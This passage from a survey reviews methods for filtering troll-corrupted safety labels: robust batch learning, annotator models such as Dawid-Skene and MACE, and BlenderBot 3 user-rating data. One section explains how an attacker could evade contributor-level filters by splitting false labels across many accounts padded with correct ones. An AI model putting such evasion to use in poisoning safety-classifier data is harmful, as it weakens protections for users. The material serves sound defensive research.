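Here η is the largest difference between any honest contributor's frequencies and the true ones, and the error is the sum of the differences over all kinds of message. They also prove that no method can reliably get the error below 2η + s / √(2n), even with unlimited contributors. If honest contributors are all alike and a tenth of contributors are trolls, this limit is 7.1% with one message each, 2.2% with ten and 0.7% with a hundred.

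The guarantee holds even if trolls coordinate and see all the honest data before choosing their own, so it covers much more sophisticated trolls than SafetyMix does. But it relies on a strong assumption about honest contributors, that each one's messages are independent draws from nearly the same source. Real people return to the same topics, so their messages aren't independent. They also differ from each other, as when one person writes about football and another about divorce. The η term measures that difference, which doesn't shrink as contributors send more messages.

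Qiao and Valiant also assume that fewer than one contributor in 900 is a troll, and the running time of their main algorithm grows exponentially with the number of kinds of message. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) presents much faster methods. These search for a large group of contributors whose records vary no more than they would under honest sampling, then average over that group.

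Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, give a fast method that tolerates far more trolls, with a proof for troll shares up to 40%. For a given set of message types, say insults marked safe, it works as follows:

1. Find the share of each contributor's messages that belongs to the set, and take the median of those shares.
2. Give a contributor a corruption score of zero if their share is within a margin of the median. Otherwise, the score is the square of the distance.
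3. If the total score is too high, delete a contributor at random, with a probability proportional to their score. Repeat until the total is acceptable.

If the honest data fits the theory's assumptions, each deletion has at least a 95% chance of removing a troll. In simulations with up to 49% bad contributors, the method performed nearly as well as an oracle given their identities.

The proof's margin, 3 × √(ln(16.3 / s) / n), is too wide for short records, though. For a troll share s of 10% and n = 10 messages per contributor, it is 2.1. Two shares can never differ by more than 1, so the method would delete nobody. Even the most extreme contributor would need at least 46 messages to score above zero. A practical version could use a narrower margin, but the proof would no longer apply.

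### From frequencies to classifiers

Learning how common each kind of message is would not give a developer a toxicity classifier. The 2020 paper by Jain and Orlitsky extends the theory to classification with two labels. It compares the trained classifier with the best one in whatever family the developer has chosen, such as all networks of a given design. With enough contributors and a troll share of at most 40%, the extra error is at most a constant times

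s × √(log(1/s) / n)

Ten times as many messages per person therefore cut the guaranteed limit on the damage to a little under a third of its previous value. The theorem does not give the constant, so the formula describes how the limit changes but cannot predict the error on a particular dataset.

The number of contributors required grows with 1/s² and with the VC dimension of the classifier family, which measures how many different ways its classifiers can divide up a set of messages. For a neural network with hundreds of millions of parameters, the required number probably exceeds the world's population. Jain and Orlitsky prove that a suitable selection of contributors exists, but they give no fast way to find it for general classifiers. Their fast algorithm covers classifiers that judge each example by a single number, such as a filter that flags messages when a profanity score falls within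 certain ranges.

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) bears more directly on the choice between filtering messages and filtering contributors. It proves that if fewer than half of the contributors are corrupt, a method exists whose error approaches the best possible as the number of messages from each contributor grows. Kearns and Li had shown that this is impossible when an adversary controls a fixed share of a single pool of examples.

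The gain comes from knowing who sent each message. Konstantinov and colleagues show that if a developer merges everyone's data before training, then with any training method, however robust, there are cases where the error stays above s / (8(1 − s)) at least one time in twenty, where s is the share of contributors who are trolls. For a troll share of 10%, that is about 1.4%, and longer records from each contributor don't reduce it. The result applies to every message-level filter, since these filters work on the merged data. The 1.4% is a lower bound on the worst-case error, and actual errors can be much larger.

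The method compares contributors in pairs. For each pair, it looks for the classifier whose error rates on the two people's messages differ most, and uses that difference as the distance between the two people. The developer trusts anyone who is close to at least half of the other contributors. Because most contributors are honest, everyone trusted must be close to at least one honest person, so any remaining troll's data is too similar to honest data to do much harm.

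If each person sent ten messages, this comparison would fail for a neural network. A flexible network could label all of one helper's messages correctly and all of another's wrongly, so two helpers would look as different as possible. The method needs enough data from each person to constrain the classifier. Adding more people is not enough, because Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that with a fixed share of trolls, some error can remain however many people contribute, unless each one sends more messages.

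None of these guarantees apply to SafetyMix. Half of its contributors are trolls, so it has no honest majority, and each contributor sends only about ten messages. The success of combined removal against plain trolls depends on factors the theory leaves out, including a pretrained network and trolls who don't try to hide.

### Using trusted data to weigh contributors

A developer with some trusted data doesn't need most contributors to be honest. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) measure the distance between each contributor's data and a small trusted set, then give each contributor a weight in training. The weights favour people whose data resembles the trusted set, but they also spread influence over many people, because relying on two or three would make the classifier too sensitive to chance. A single setting controls the balance, from weighting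 everyone equally to using only the contributor whose data is closest to the trusted set.

They tested this on 957 Amazon products, with 100 training reviews for each. For each product, they trained a classifier to tell positive from negative reviews, using that product's 100 reviews as the trusted set and the other products' reviews as outside sources. The average error was 28.9% with the weights, 30.1% with the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% with all the reviews merged. Nobody had sabotaged these reviews, so the gain came from giving less weight to products whose reviews were less relevant.

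In a second experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert divided pictures of animals into 60 groups of 500, kept one group as trusted data and corrupted some of the other 59. In one version, they gave every picture in a corrupted group the same label, much as a safe or unsafe troll would. In another, they shuffled the labels within each corrupted group, which resembles careless labelling. In the other four, they damaged the pictures or the features computed from them.

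When 40 of the 59 groups were corrupt, weighting was clearly better than training on everything in 438 of 510 comparisons and clearly worse in none. Methods that took a median across the groups did reasonably well when fewer than half the groups were corrupt, but failed beyond that point. When all 59 groups were corrupt, weighting did as well as training on the trusted data alone in every comparison.

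These results are encouraging for services with a few large sources, such as forums that share their moderation records. They are weaker evidence about individual chatbot users, because each source had at least 100 examples and the classifiers were simple and linear. The developer would also need subtle insults in the trusted set to recognize a gaslight troll, because ordinary messages wouldn't reveal that somebody mislabels subtle insults.

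### New accounts and many accounts

Contributor-level filters can only pool messages that the developer knows came from the same person. A newcomer has no record to pool. With a 25% error rate and a rule that drops anyone whose labels the model disputes at least half the time, the outcome depends strongly on how much people have sent:

| Messages per account | Helpers dropped | Trolls dropped |
|---|---|---|
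| 1 | 25.0% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 7.8% | 90.5% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 94.7% |

When each account has only one message, the contributor-level filter is just a message-level filter. Soft PURR can't calculate a score for such an account without an extra rule, because there are no other messages to average. If the developer assumes newcomers are trustworthy, trolls gain by opening new accounts, but if the developer assumes they aren't, many honest people's first messages go unused.

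A troll can exploit this by spreading their messages over many accounts. Suppose 90 helpers send ten messages each, and one attacker sends 100 messages and flips 80% of their labels. In every row of the next table, the attacker supplies a tenth of the data and the developer applies the same rule.

| Attacker's accounts | Share of all accounts | Attacker's messages kept | False labels among them |
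|---|---|---|---|
| 1 account, 100 messages | 1.1% | almost none | almost none |
| 10 accounts, 10 messages each | 10% | about 10 | about 7 |
| 100 accounts, 1 message each | 53% | 35 | 20 |

Splitting messages across accounts hides the attacker's record and also makes the attacker look like a majority. The theoretical guarantees depend on the number of contributors, and each account counts as one, so a single person with 53% of the accounts would void any guarantee that assumes an honest majority. The developer could limit this by weighting accounts by the number of messages they send, but then one very active troll would have more influence.

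A developer could also ignore an account's labels until it has sent ten messages. This makes splitting more work, since 100 accounts would need 1,000 messages, but it also delays the use of honest newcomers' data. The extra messages might not hinder an attacker with an automated script much. The attacker could fill each account's record with nine correct labels and one false one. The model's predictions would then differ from about 30% of the account's labels, and the rule would drop only 15% of such accounts. Supplying nine correct labels for every false one is an inefficient way to corrupt the data as a whole, but it could still suit someone who cares about a single topic or phrase and puts all of the false labels there.

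Security researchers call the use of many false identities a sybil attack, and Konstantinov and Lampert point to separate work on preventing it. Their method helps somewhat because the developer compares accounts with trusted data, which an attacker can't change by controlling most of the accounts. But an account with one message gives the developer almost nothing to compare, so the developer still needs another way to link accounts or make new ones harder to create, such as phone verification or a limit on registrations.

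## Telling bad faith from honest disagreement

All the filters so far penalize a label when it differs from the prediction of a model trained on other people's labels. That is reasonable if every message has one correct label, but attentive, well-meaning people also disagree about what is toxic. Most people might mark "Only an idiot puts pineapple on pizza" unsafe because of the word "idiot", while one contributor, reading it as a joke, marks it safe. These filters cannot distinguish that label from a troll's.

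This can exclude many honest dissenters. The earlier rule drops anyone whose labels differ from a model's at least five times in ten. If the model is wrong on a quarter of messages, the rule would drop about 8% of the people who always share the majority's view, 25% of those who honestly differ from it on a fifth of messages, and half of those who differ on two-fifths. It would also drop half of the lazy trolls.

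### How much people disagree

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 17,280 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings. (These totals are consistent only if some people took the survey more than once.) All five raters agreed on only 15% of comments. The researchers oversampled comments likely to divide people, so ordinary conversation would probably produce less disagreement.

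The paper compares participants' ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw. When Perspective rated a comment at least 90% likely to be toxic, participants agreed only about half the time (the paper gives 50%, 51% and 45% in different places). Some of this gap is classifier error rather than a difference of opinion. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, although every rater found it harmless. Of the 100 comments that Perspective overrated most, 82 contained profanity that participants didn't mind.

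With other traits held constant, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not. People who had seen others targeted had lower odds, 0.78 times those of people who had not.

Kumar and colleagues then gave each participant a personal threshold for Perspective's scores, the one that best matched which comments that person wanted to see. Accuracy averaged 68%, compared with 37% for the best single threshold, which they report as an 86% improvement. Setting thresholds by demographic group improved accuracy by at most 20.6%, for age groups.

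The 86% overstates the benefit, because the single threshold was a very weak baseline. Kumar and colleagues chose it to maximize F1, and its precision was 35% and its accuracy 37%. Those figures imply that it flagged nearly everything, while people wanted to hide only about a third of the comments. A filter that flagged nothing would have been right about 65% of the time, almost as often as the personal thresholds. Each personal threshold also rests on about 20 ratings, and the researchers don't describe testing it on comments they hadn't used to set it.

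*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 posts, then measured their attitudes with questionnaires. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between people. Ratings were higher among people who believed more strongly that hate speech is harmful (0.53) and lower among those who more strongly supported unrestricted offensive speech (−0.47). A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, found weaker effects in the same direction for racist beliefs and belief in the harm of hate speech.

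Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black posts toxic but more likely to rate posts in African American English toxic. A single transition matrix would average these two tendencies into one error rate that describes neither. They also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs. A developer who used Perspective to check contributors' labels would therefore tend to trust those people more than others on such posts.

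The most detailed evidence on chatbot conversations comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 123 raters each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining raters still disagreed often, and their majority verdict differed from an expert's on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. Measured against the expert labels, the honest majority looks rather like a group of safe trolls. This may be partly because the task covered misinformation, political endorsements and policy violations as well as abuse.

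*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models also disagreed on the safety of 10–20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a public dataset of safety labels. According to the paper, human annotators would probably differ more, because earlier work found that they disagree with each other more than models do. If so, replacing the human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels without anybody acting in bad faith.

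### When several people label the same message

SafetyMix has one label per message, so its filters can compare people only through a model of the text. When several people label each message, a developer can compare them directly. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who developed it for medical records in which observers may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true answer.

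The method gives each annotator their own transition matrix. It alternates between estimating the true label of each message from the current matrices and updating the matrices from those estimates. Most people who use the method take the majority vote as the first estimate of each label.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each label the same ten messages, the first five of which are unsafe. Ana misses one insult, Ben flags one harmless message, and Cal gives every message the wrong label.

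| Messages | Truth | Ana | Ben | Cal | Majority | Chance of unsafe after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | 100% |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | 80% |
| 6 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 20% |
| 7–10 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | 0% |

The majority is wrong about messages 5 and 6 because Cal sides with whoever made the mistake. If the developer provisionally treats the majority vote as the truth, five messages are unsafe and five are safe. Ana then appears to miss one of the five unsafe messages and flag none of the safe ones. Ben appears to miss no unsafe messages and flag one of the five safe ones. Cal appears to be wrong about four of the five messages in each group.

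For message 5, Ana said "safe", Ben said "unsafe" and Cal said "safe". The developer multiplies the chances of those three answers under each possible truth:

if unsafe: 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.16

if safe: 1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The two kinds of message are equally common, so the chance that message 5 is unsafe is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80%. The same calculation gives message 6 a 20% chance of being unsafe. Both labels are now right, although the majority had them wrong. When the developer updates the matrices, Cal's estimated error rate rises from 80% to 96%, and further rounds bring it close to 100%.

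Cal's labels were all false, but the developer could still use them to settle the two messages on which Ana and Ben disagreed. If Cal had chosen labels by tossing a coin, and the developer had estimated this correctly, both products would contain a factor of 0.5 for Cal's answer. That factor would cancel, leaving messages 5 and 6 at 50%. A developer can therefore correct for someone who consistently flips labels, but can only ignore someone who labels at random.

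Ten messages are far too few in practice. Ana's false-alarm rate of zero, for instance, comes from five messages, but the calculation treats it as certain. The method also starts from the majority vote, so it would rate flippers as reliable if they outnumbered honest annotators.

Coordinated trolls cause a more serious problem because they violate the method's assumption that contributors' mistakes are independent given the true label. Suppose five accounts, each right 90% of the time, label an insult, and three say "safe" while two say "unsafe". If safe and unsafe messages are equally common, the method gives a 90% chance that the message is safe, since three independent mistakes are less likely than two. But if one troll runs all three "safe" accounts, their labels should count as one, and the same calculation gives a 90% chance that the message is unsafe.

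The next update makes this worse by counting the two honest people's correct "unsafe" labels as mistakes. Trolls who label everything else correctly will keep a high estimated accuracy. Honest people with similar beliefs also violate the independence assumption, so a large group that shares one view of free speech can make a smaller group look incompetent.

### Estimating who is guessing

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) instead attributes bad labels to some paid workers who click without reading to maximize their earnings. MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, therefore assumes that on each message a person either gives the true label or guesses. Their competence, θ, is the probability that they give the true label without guessing. When they guess, they choose "unsafe" with a fixed personal probability g, so someone who always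 clicks "safe" has a g of zero. The method infers θ, g and the true labels together, without any trusted data.

With two labels, the link to the transition matrix is simple. A person marks a safe message unsafe only by guessing, so p = (1 − θ) × g. They mark an unsafe message safe only by guessing the other way, so q = (1 − θ) × (1 − g). Adding these gives p + q = 1 − θ, or

θ = 1 − p − q

Competence is therefore the same score that measured how informative each type of contributor's labels were. A full flipper scores −1, but MACE's competence is a probability and can't be negative. MACE can at best treat Cal as someone who always guesses, so it would leave undecided messages 5 and 6, which Dawid and Skene's method got right. MACE's simpler description fits lazy and safe trolls well.

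In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods remove spammers or people with unusual opinions. They used the full DICES data, including the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had rejected, and a survey of 207 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 40 of them known spammers. They ranked people by MACE's competence score and by two scores based mainly on agreement with others, then removed the lowest-ranked.

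The best results came from removing only 2–4% of people. On DICES that is at most five raters, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers would remain even if every removal were correct. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% moved the average label away from the genuine raters' average, because the methods increasingly removed people who disagreed.

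Most spammers had label patterns within the normal range. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, but the methods worked best on simulated spammers who clicked at random. Just over 60% of the genuine DICES ratings were "safe", so a person who always answers "safe" agrees with others quite often. MACE found every simulated spammer of this kind in DICES, but the agreement scores did no better than removing nobody, and MACE also failed on the survey.

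Aroyo and colleagues had rejected some raters because they gave every conversation the same label, so the finding that real spammers repeat themselves is partly a result of how the researchers identified them. These spammers were also mostly people suspected of rushing through paid work. A troll who wants to damage a classifier has more reason to imitate a genuine rater, so trolls could be even harder to detect.

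### Keeping the disagreement

One way to protect dissenters is to train the classifier on the whole distribution of labels. If four of five people mark a message unsafe, its target becomes 0.8 instead of 1. Scattered trolls shift the targets of disputed messages only slightly. If a tenth of raters flip every label, a message that 60% of honest raters consider unsafe gets a target of 0.58 instead of 0.6. A message that all honest raters consider unsafe shifts more, from 1 to 0.9.

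The main cost of using the distribution of ratings is buying more labels. In a pilot with ten ratings per comment, Kumar and colleagues found that the first two ratings came within 10% of the final average for 37% of comments, and the first five did so for 78%. On a fixed budget, a developer who buys five labels per message instead of one can label only a fifth as many messages. The distribution also doesn't show who disagrees. A 60% score could mean that people are divided at random, or that nearly everyone in the group under attack objects and others don't.

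*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) addresses that second problem by training a model to predict how each annotator would label a new message. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women. The system then repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their labels and combines them. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries for a toxicity task, the classification changed for 14% of comments. The share of non-white members on their juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. The system's average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that made the same prediction for everyone.

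A jury makes explicit whose opinion counts, but somebody still has to make that choice. The developer also needs personal information about contributors and enough labels from each to predict their behaviour, and an anonymous visitor who rates ten chatbot messages provides neither. Jury learning doesn't solve the troll problem by itself, because if a troll's labels are in the data, the system learns to imitate the troll and may put that imitation on a jury.

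*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model designed to remove spam while preserving dissent. The model resembles MACE but estimates a separate true label for each group of annotators, so a person counts as guessing only when they depart from their own group. In simulations with an 80% majority, a 20% minority and varying amounts of random spam, its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which had counted some of the disagreement between the groups as incompetence.

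Recovering a small group's opinion takes many labels per message. Five were enough for 92% accuracy when the group made up 30% of annotators, but a group of 10% would need more than 15. On real data, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than classifiers trained on majority or MACE labels, but the differences for offensiveness were not significant. When Ivey and colleagues read the offensive comments, they found that people disagreed for reasons that demographic groups didn't capture, such as whether swearing spoils an encouraging remark.

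The simulated spammers labelled at random, unlike the real ones in DICES. A coordinated group of trolls could be much harder to detect. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers without demographic information might group people by how they label. Trolls who all mark the same insults safe could then form a separate group, and the model would preserve their labels as a legitimate minority opinion.

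### Messages with known answers

A developer can also test contributors on messages that almost everyone agrees on, and leave them free to disagree about the rest. Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues (2020) did this in *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* when they collected labels for about 44,000 news comments. They asked paid annotators whether each comment belonged in a healthy conversation and whether it was hostile, sarcastic, condescending and so on. One comment in every batch of seven was a hidden test. The researchers removed anyone whose accuracy on the tests fell to 78% or below and discarded all of that person's earlier work.

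They used only clear cases as tests, and included very few for the most open-ended question, whether a comment belonged in a healthy conversation. They also weighted each remaining vote by the annotator's test score. In their example, annotators with scores of 0.78, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 answer "yes" and one with a perfect score answers "no". The "yes" votes add up to 3.48 out of 4.48, so the label is "yes" with a confidence of 0.78, slightly lower than the 0.80 from an unweighted vote.

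The choice of test messages matters more than the pass mark. If the developer had tested contributors against expert verdicts on the DICES conversations, a person who always voted with the crowd's majority would have scored 66% and failed. The tests also need enough unsafe messages that someone who marks everything safe will fail.

In Price's design, one in seven of the messages that annotators rate is a test, and the tests are unreliable for people who rate few messages. Suppose each test has a single safe or unsafe answer and everyone takes nine. To score above 78%, a person must get at least eight right. About 93% of people who answer clear cases correctly 95% of the time would pass, compared with 7% of lazy trolls and 2% of people who guess at random. But each person would have to rate 63 messages to take nine tests. A chatbot user who rates ten messages would probably see only one or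 two tests, and someone guessing at random passes a single test half the time. Users of a public chatbot also choose what to talk about, so the developer would have to interrupt them with unrelated messages to test them.

A few tests can still help indirectly. The MACE software lets users supply messages with known answers to guide its estimates, and the Information Sciences Institute, which distributes it, reports that this improves accuracy. Fleisig and colleagues recommend combining such tests with information from outside the labels, such as how long a person spends on each message. Aroyo and colleagues used timing this way, looking for raters who often took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time.

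Test messages with obvious answers and checks on response time catch people who don't read the messages, but they miss a patient troll who reads everything, answers the obvious cases correctly and lies only about subtle insults. Honest people disagree about subtle insults, so the troll's labels can be identical to those of a sincere contributor who finds the same remarks harmless.

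## What happened with real chatbot users

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the public on August 5, 2022. Any adult in the United States could chat with it on a website after accepting terms that let Meta release conversations for research. Users could keep a conversation out of the release by unticking a box. They could also rate each of the bot's messages thumb up or thumb down. A thumb down opened a menu of reasons: off topic or ignoring the user, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam or advertising, and other.

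Contributors to SafetyMix label the messages they send, whereas BlenderBot's users rated only the bot's messages. A user could therefore insult the bot and still rate its replies honestly.

*BlenderBot 3* explains that Meta planned to train on the conversations in large batches and did not update the model while people were talking to it. A troll could not change how the bot answered other people until the next training run, which left time to filter the data. A safety classifier and a list of keywords also checked users' messages and the replies the bot was about to send. When they flagged one, the bot changed the subject.

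### The first test on real messages

Ju and colleagues took 527 messages that people had sent to the bot in 81 conversations. Three paid workers read each message in context and answered the question "Is the last message a good response?", and the majority answer was used. The researchers discarded all answers from any worker who failed a hidden test conversation.

Workers judged 31% of human messages in the deployment data to be poor. They judged 42% of those, or about 13% of all human messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Most of the other poor messages were off topic or made no sense.

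Ju and colleagues then compared two ways of finding the poor messages. Both used scores from Dinan's safety classifier, which was trained on paid workers' messages and Wikipedia comments but no BlenderBot conversations. The message-level method used only each message's own score. Soft PURR combined that score with the average score of the sender's other messages, and it gave a better trade-off between precision and recall at several weightings of the two.

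This experiment tested the detection of poor messages rather than false labels, because the users had not labelled their own messages. Ju and colleagues treated every message as if its sender had marked it safe, which they compared to the gaslight troll's situation. Soft PURR had failed against gaslight trolls in SafetyMix, where the checking model learned about subtle insults only from the trolls. In this test the checking model had learned from paid workers, so the users could not mislead it.

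Finding rude messages is also a different goal from improving a toxicity classifier. "You're a fool" is a poor message, but with the right label it is a good training example. Ju and colleagues did not train a classifier on the filtered messages, so the test doesn't show whether filtering would have lowered the classifier's error. The sample was also small, with roughly 160 poor messages, and a few very hostile people could have sent many of them.

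### Who was hostile

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed far more of the data for *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, the paper that introduced an updated bot, BlenderBot 3x. They studied 227,637 conversations from the launch to November 17, 2022, with about 2.5 million messages from people and 2.8 million from the bot.

They classed 60,128 of these conversations as adversarial because the bot's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. These conversations are called hostile here because "adversarial" describes messages designed to fool a classifier, which the people in them were not necessarily writing. Three workers judged samples of messages from both groups.

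| Workers' verdict | Standard conversations | Hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Human messages that were good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Human messages that were inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot messages that were good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Bot messages that were inappropriate | 0.6% | 2.4% |

Under the 5% rule, a single flagged message is enough to put a conversation of fewer than 20 messages in the hostile group, so one false alarm could put a polite person there. Xu and colleagues call the split relatively arbitrary and also tried other limits. With a limit of 1%, the hostile group grew to 106,908 conversations, and the share of good human messages was 80.7% in the standard group and 55.2% in the hostile one. The gap between the groups therefore doesn't depend much on the limit chosen.

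Hostile conversations had more inappropriate messages partly because a classifier that looks for such messages sorted the conversations. But people in hostile conversations also sent more of the other kinds of poor message. Of the human messages that weren't inappropriate, workers judged 41% to be poor in hostile conversations, compared with 21% in standard ones. People who send nonsense may also send messages that look toxic, which may explain how Soft PURR could find poor messages with a classifier that only recognizes toxic ones.

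Publicity may have changed who used the chatbot. According to Xu and colleagues, a small advertising campaign before the launch attracted far fewer hostile conversations than they saw afterward. After the launch brought news coverage, many people wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. But the workers' ratings do not clearly show this change. They judged 31% of human messages poor in the early data and 34% in the later data, while the share they judged inappropriate fell from about 13% to 10%. The early figures probably come from the 527 messages in Ju's test, which are too few to settle the question.

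The design of a service may also affect how many users troll. Xu and colleagues point to LIGHT, a text adventure game that scored players on how well they played their characters, and where most players behaved well. The share of trolls on one service is therefore a poor predictor of the share on another.

### How good the ratings were

Only 31% of BlenderBot's users rated anything, and they rated about 4% of the bot's messages. To check the ratings, Xu and colleagues had workers judge some of the same messages. The table shows the share that a majority of the workers called good.

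| User's rating | Bot messages | Good overall | Good in standard conversations | Good in hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Other dislike | 5,195 | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |

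The rating closest to a toxicity label is "inappropriate", and workers called 45.8% of the messages with that rating good. Some of these ratings were probably malicious or careless, but others must have come from people who were offended by something the workers found harmless. The workers' verdicts don't show which are which. Workers may not have agreed with the users about all of the remaining 54.2% either, because a worker who called a reply bad may have thought it nonsensical rather than rude.

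The ratings were still informative. Workers called only 17.5% of unrated messages bad, and they were about three times as likely to call a message bad if it had been rated "inappropriate".

A bigger problem for a toxicity classifier is that people rarely used this rating, about once in 1,200 bot messages. Workers judged 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, which would be about 30,000 in the whole dataset. Even if every "inappropriate" rating on a message that workers called bad was correct, users reported only about 1,200 of those 30,000, or 4%. A developer who assumed that unreported messages were safe would mislabel the other 96%, much as a safe troll would.

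The share of trustworthy ratings also depends on how the workers' votes are counted. In an earlier check for *BlenderBot 3*, workers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes, so dislikes looked more reliable. That check counted a message as disliked if at least one of three workers disliked it. Xu and colleagues used a majority vote, and workers agreed with 90% of likes but only 51% of dislikes, averaged over all the reasons for disliking a message. The two checks covered different conversations, but the counting rule probably explains most of the reversal. Under majority voting, about 30% of all users' ratings contradicted the workers.

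### Why hostile people often gave honest ratings

The share of good human messages was 30 percentage points lower in hostile conversations than in standard ones. The ratings differed much less. Among replies that users liked, the share that workers called good was 11 points lower in hostile conversations. But it was also 8 points lower among unrated replies, because the bot performed worse in hostile conversations. When hostile users called a reply off topic or nonsensical, workers agreed slightly more often than they did with other users.

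Xu and colleagues suggest that much of the feedback in hostile conversations was genuine. One likely reason is that users who insult the bot can still rate its replies accurately. For example, if a user swears at the bot and the safety system makes it change the subject, the user can accurately click "off topic or ignoring me". Workers judged that the bot went off topic or ignored the previous message in 10.8% of its replies in hostile conversations, compared with 7.5% in standard ones.

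Hostile users also gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer of the bot's messages, about 3% compared with 5% in standard conversations. People who came to provoke the bot may not have cared enough about its future to sabotage its training.

The "inappropriate" rating was an exception. Of the bot messages that users rated "inappropriate", workers judged 50% to be good in hostile conversations and 44% in standard ones. Some users may have accused the bot of rudeness as a joke. Still, discarding all ratings from hostile conversations would remove about as many justified complaints as unjustified ones.

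### Training on the ratings

Xu and colleagues next trained classifiers to predict whether workers would call a message good or bad. They had 94,428 thumbs ratings from users and 22,928 labels from workers, and trained on 84% of each. They cleaned the users' ratings with contributor removal.

The table's first results column shows accuracy on BlenderBot messages that all three workers agreed on. The second shows accuracy at telling safe from unsafe messages in Dinan's standard collection.

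| Training data | Good or bad | Safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings, cleaned | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Workers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Workers' labels and cleaned ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Workers' labels, ratings and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Cleaning the users' ratings raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while replacing the uncleaned ratings with workers' labels raised it by 8.1 points. The test favours the workers somewhat, because it measures agreement with people who had received the same instructions. It also includes only messages with unanimous verdicts, which leaves out those on which an honest user was most likely to disagree.

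A classifier trained on 1,931 workers' labels was 82.5% accurate, which was better than one trained on about 80,000 user ratings. Each label usually combined three workers' judgments, so the fairer comparison is about 5,800 judgments to 80,000 ratings. Adding the ratings to those 1,931 labels raised accuracy to 83.8%. With about 7,700 workers' labels, adding the ratings made almost no difference.

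If users' errors had been random, the ratings should have been much more useful. Judged against the workers' majority, 49% of users' dislikes and 10% of their likes were wrong. The balanced-error formula from the section on false labels then gives a factor of 1 − 0.49 − 0.10, or 0.41. This factor is squared, so the 80,000 ratings should have been as useful as about 80,000 × 0.41², or 13,000, correct labels. Training on about that many workers' labels gave 87.5% accuracy, but training on the ratings gave only 80.7%. Users must have differed from workers systematically, and collecting more ratings would not correct that.

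One such difference is that users rated only the bot's messages, while workers also labelled people's messages, where rudeness was far more common. Users' dislikes were also mostly for nonsensical or off-topic replies, and only 4% were for inappropriate content.

This may also explain why adding cleaned ratings to workers' labels lowered safety accuracy from 90.4% to 87.6%. The ratings contain very few examples of toxicity and many of other faults, so they could have made the classifier worse at recognizing insults. But the safety figures are hard to interpret because Dinan's test has nine safe messages for each unsafe one. If the figures are plain accuracies, a classifier that passed every message would score 90%. The drop could mean more missed insults, more false alarms or both.

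The last row shows the effect of suitable labels. Adding datasets that people had labelled specifically for toxicity raised safety accuracy to 98.2%, though those datasets included training messages from the same collection as the test messages.

### From ratings to a better chatbot

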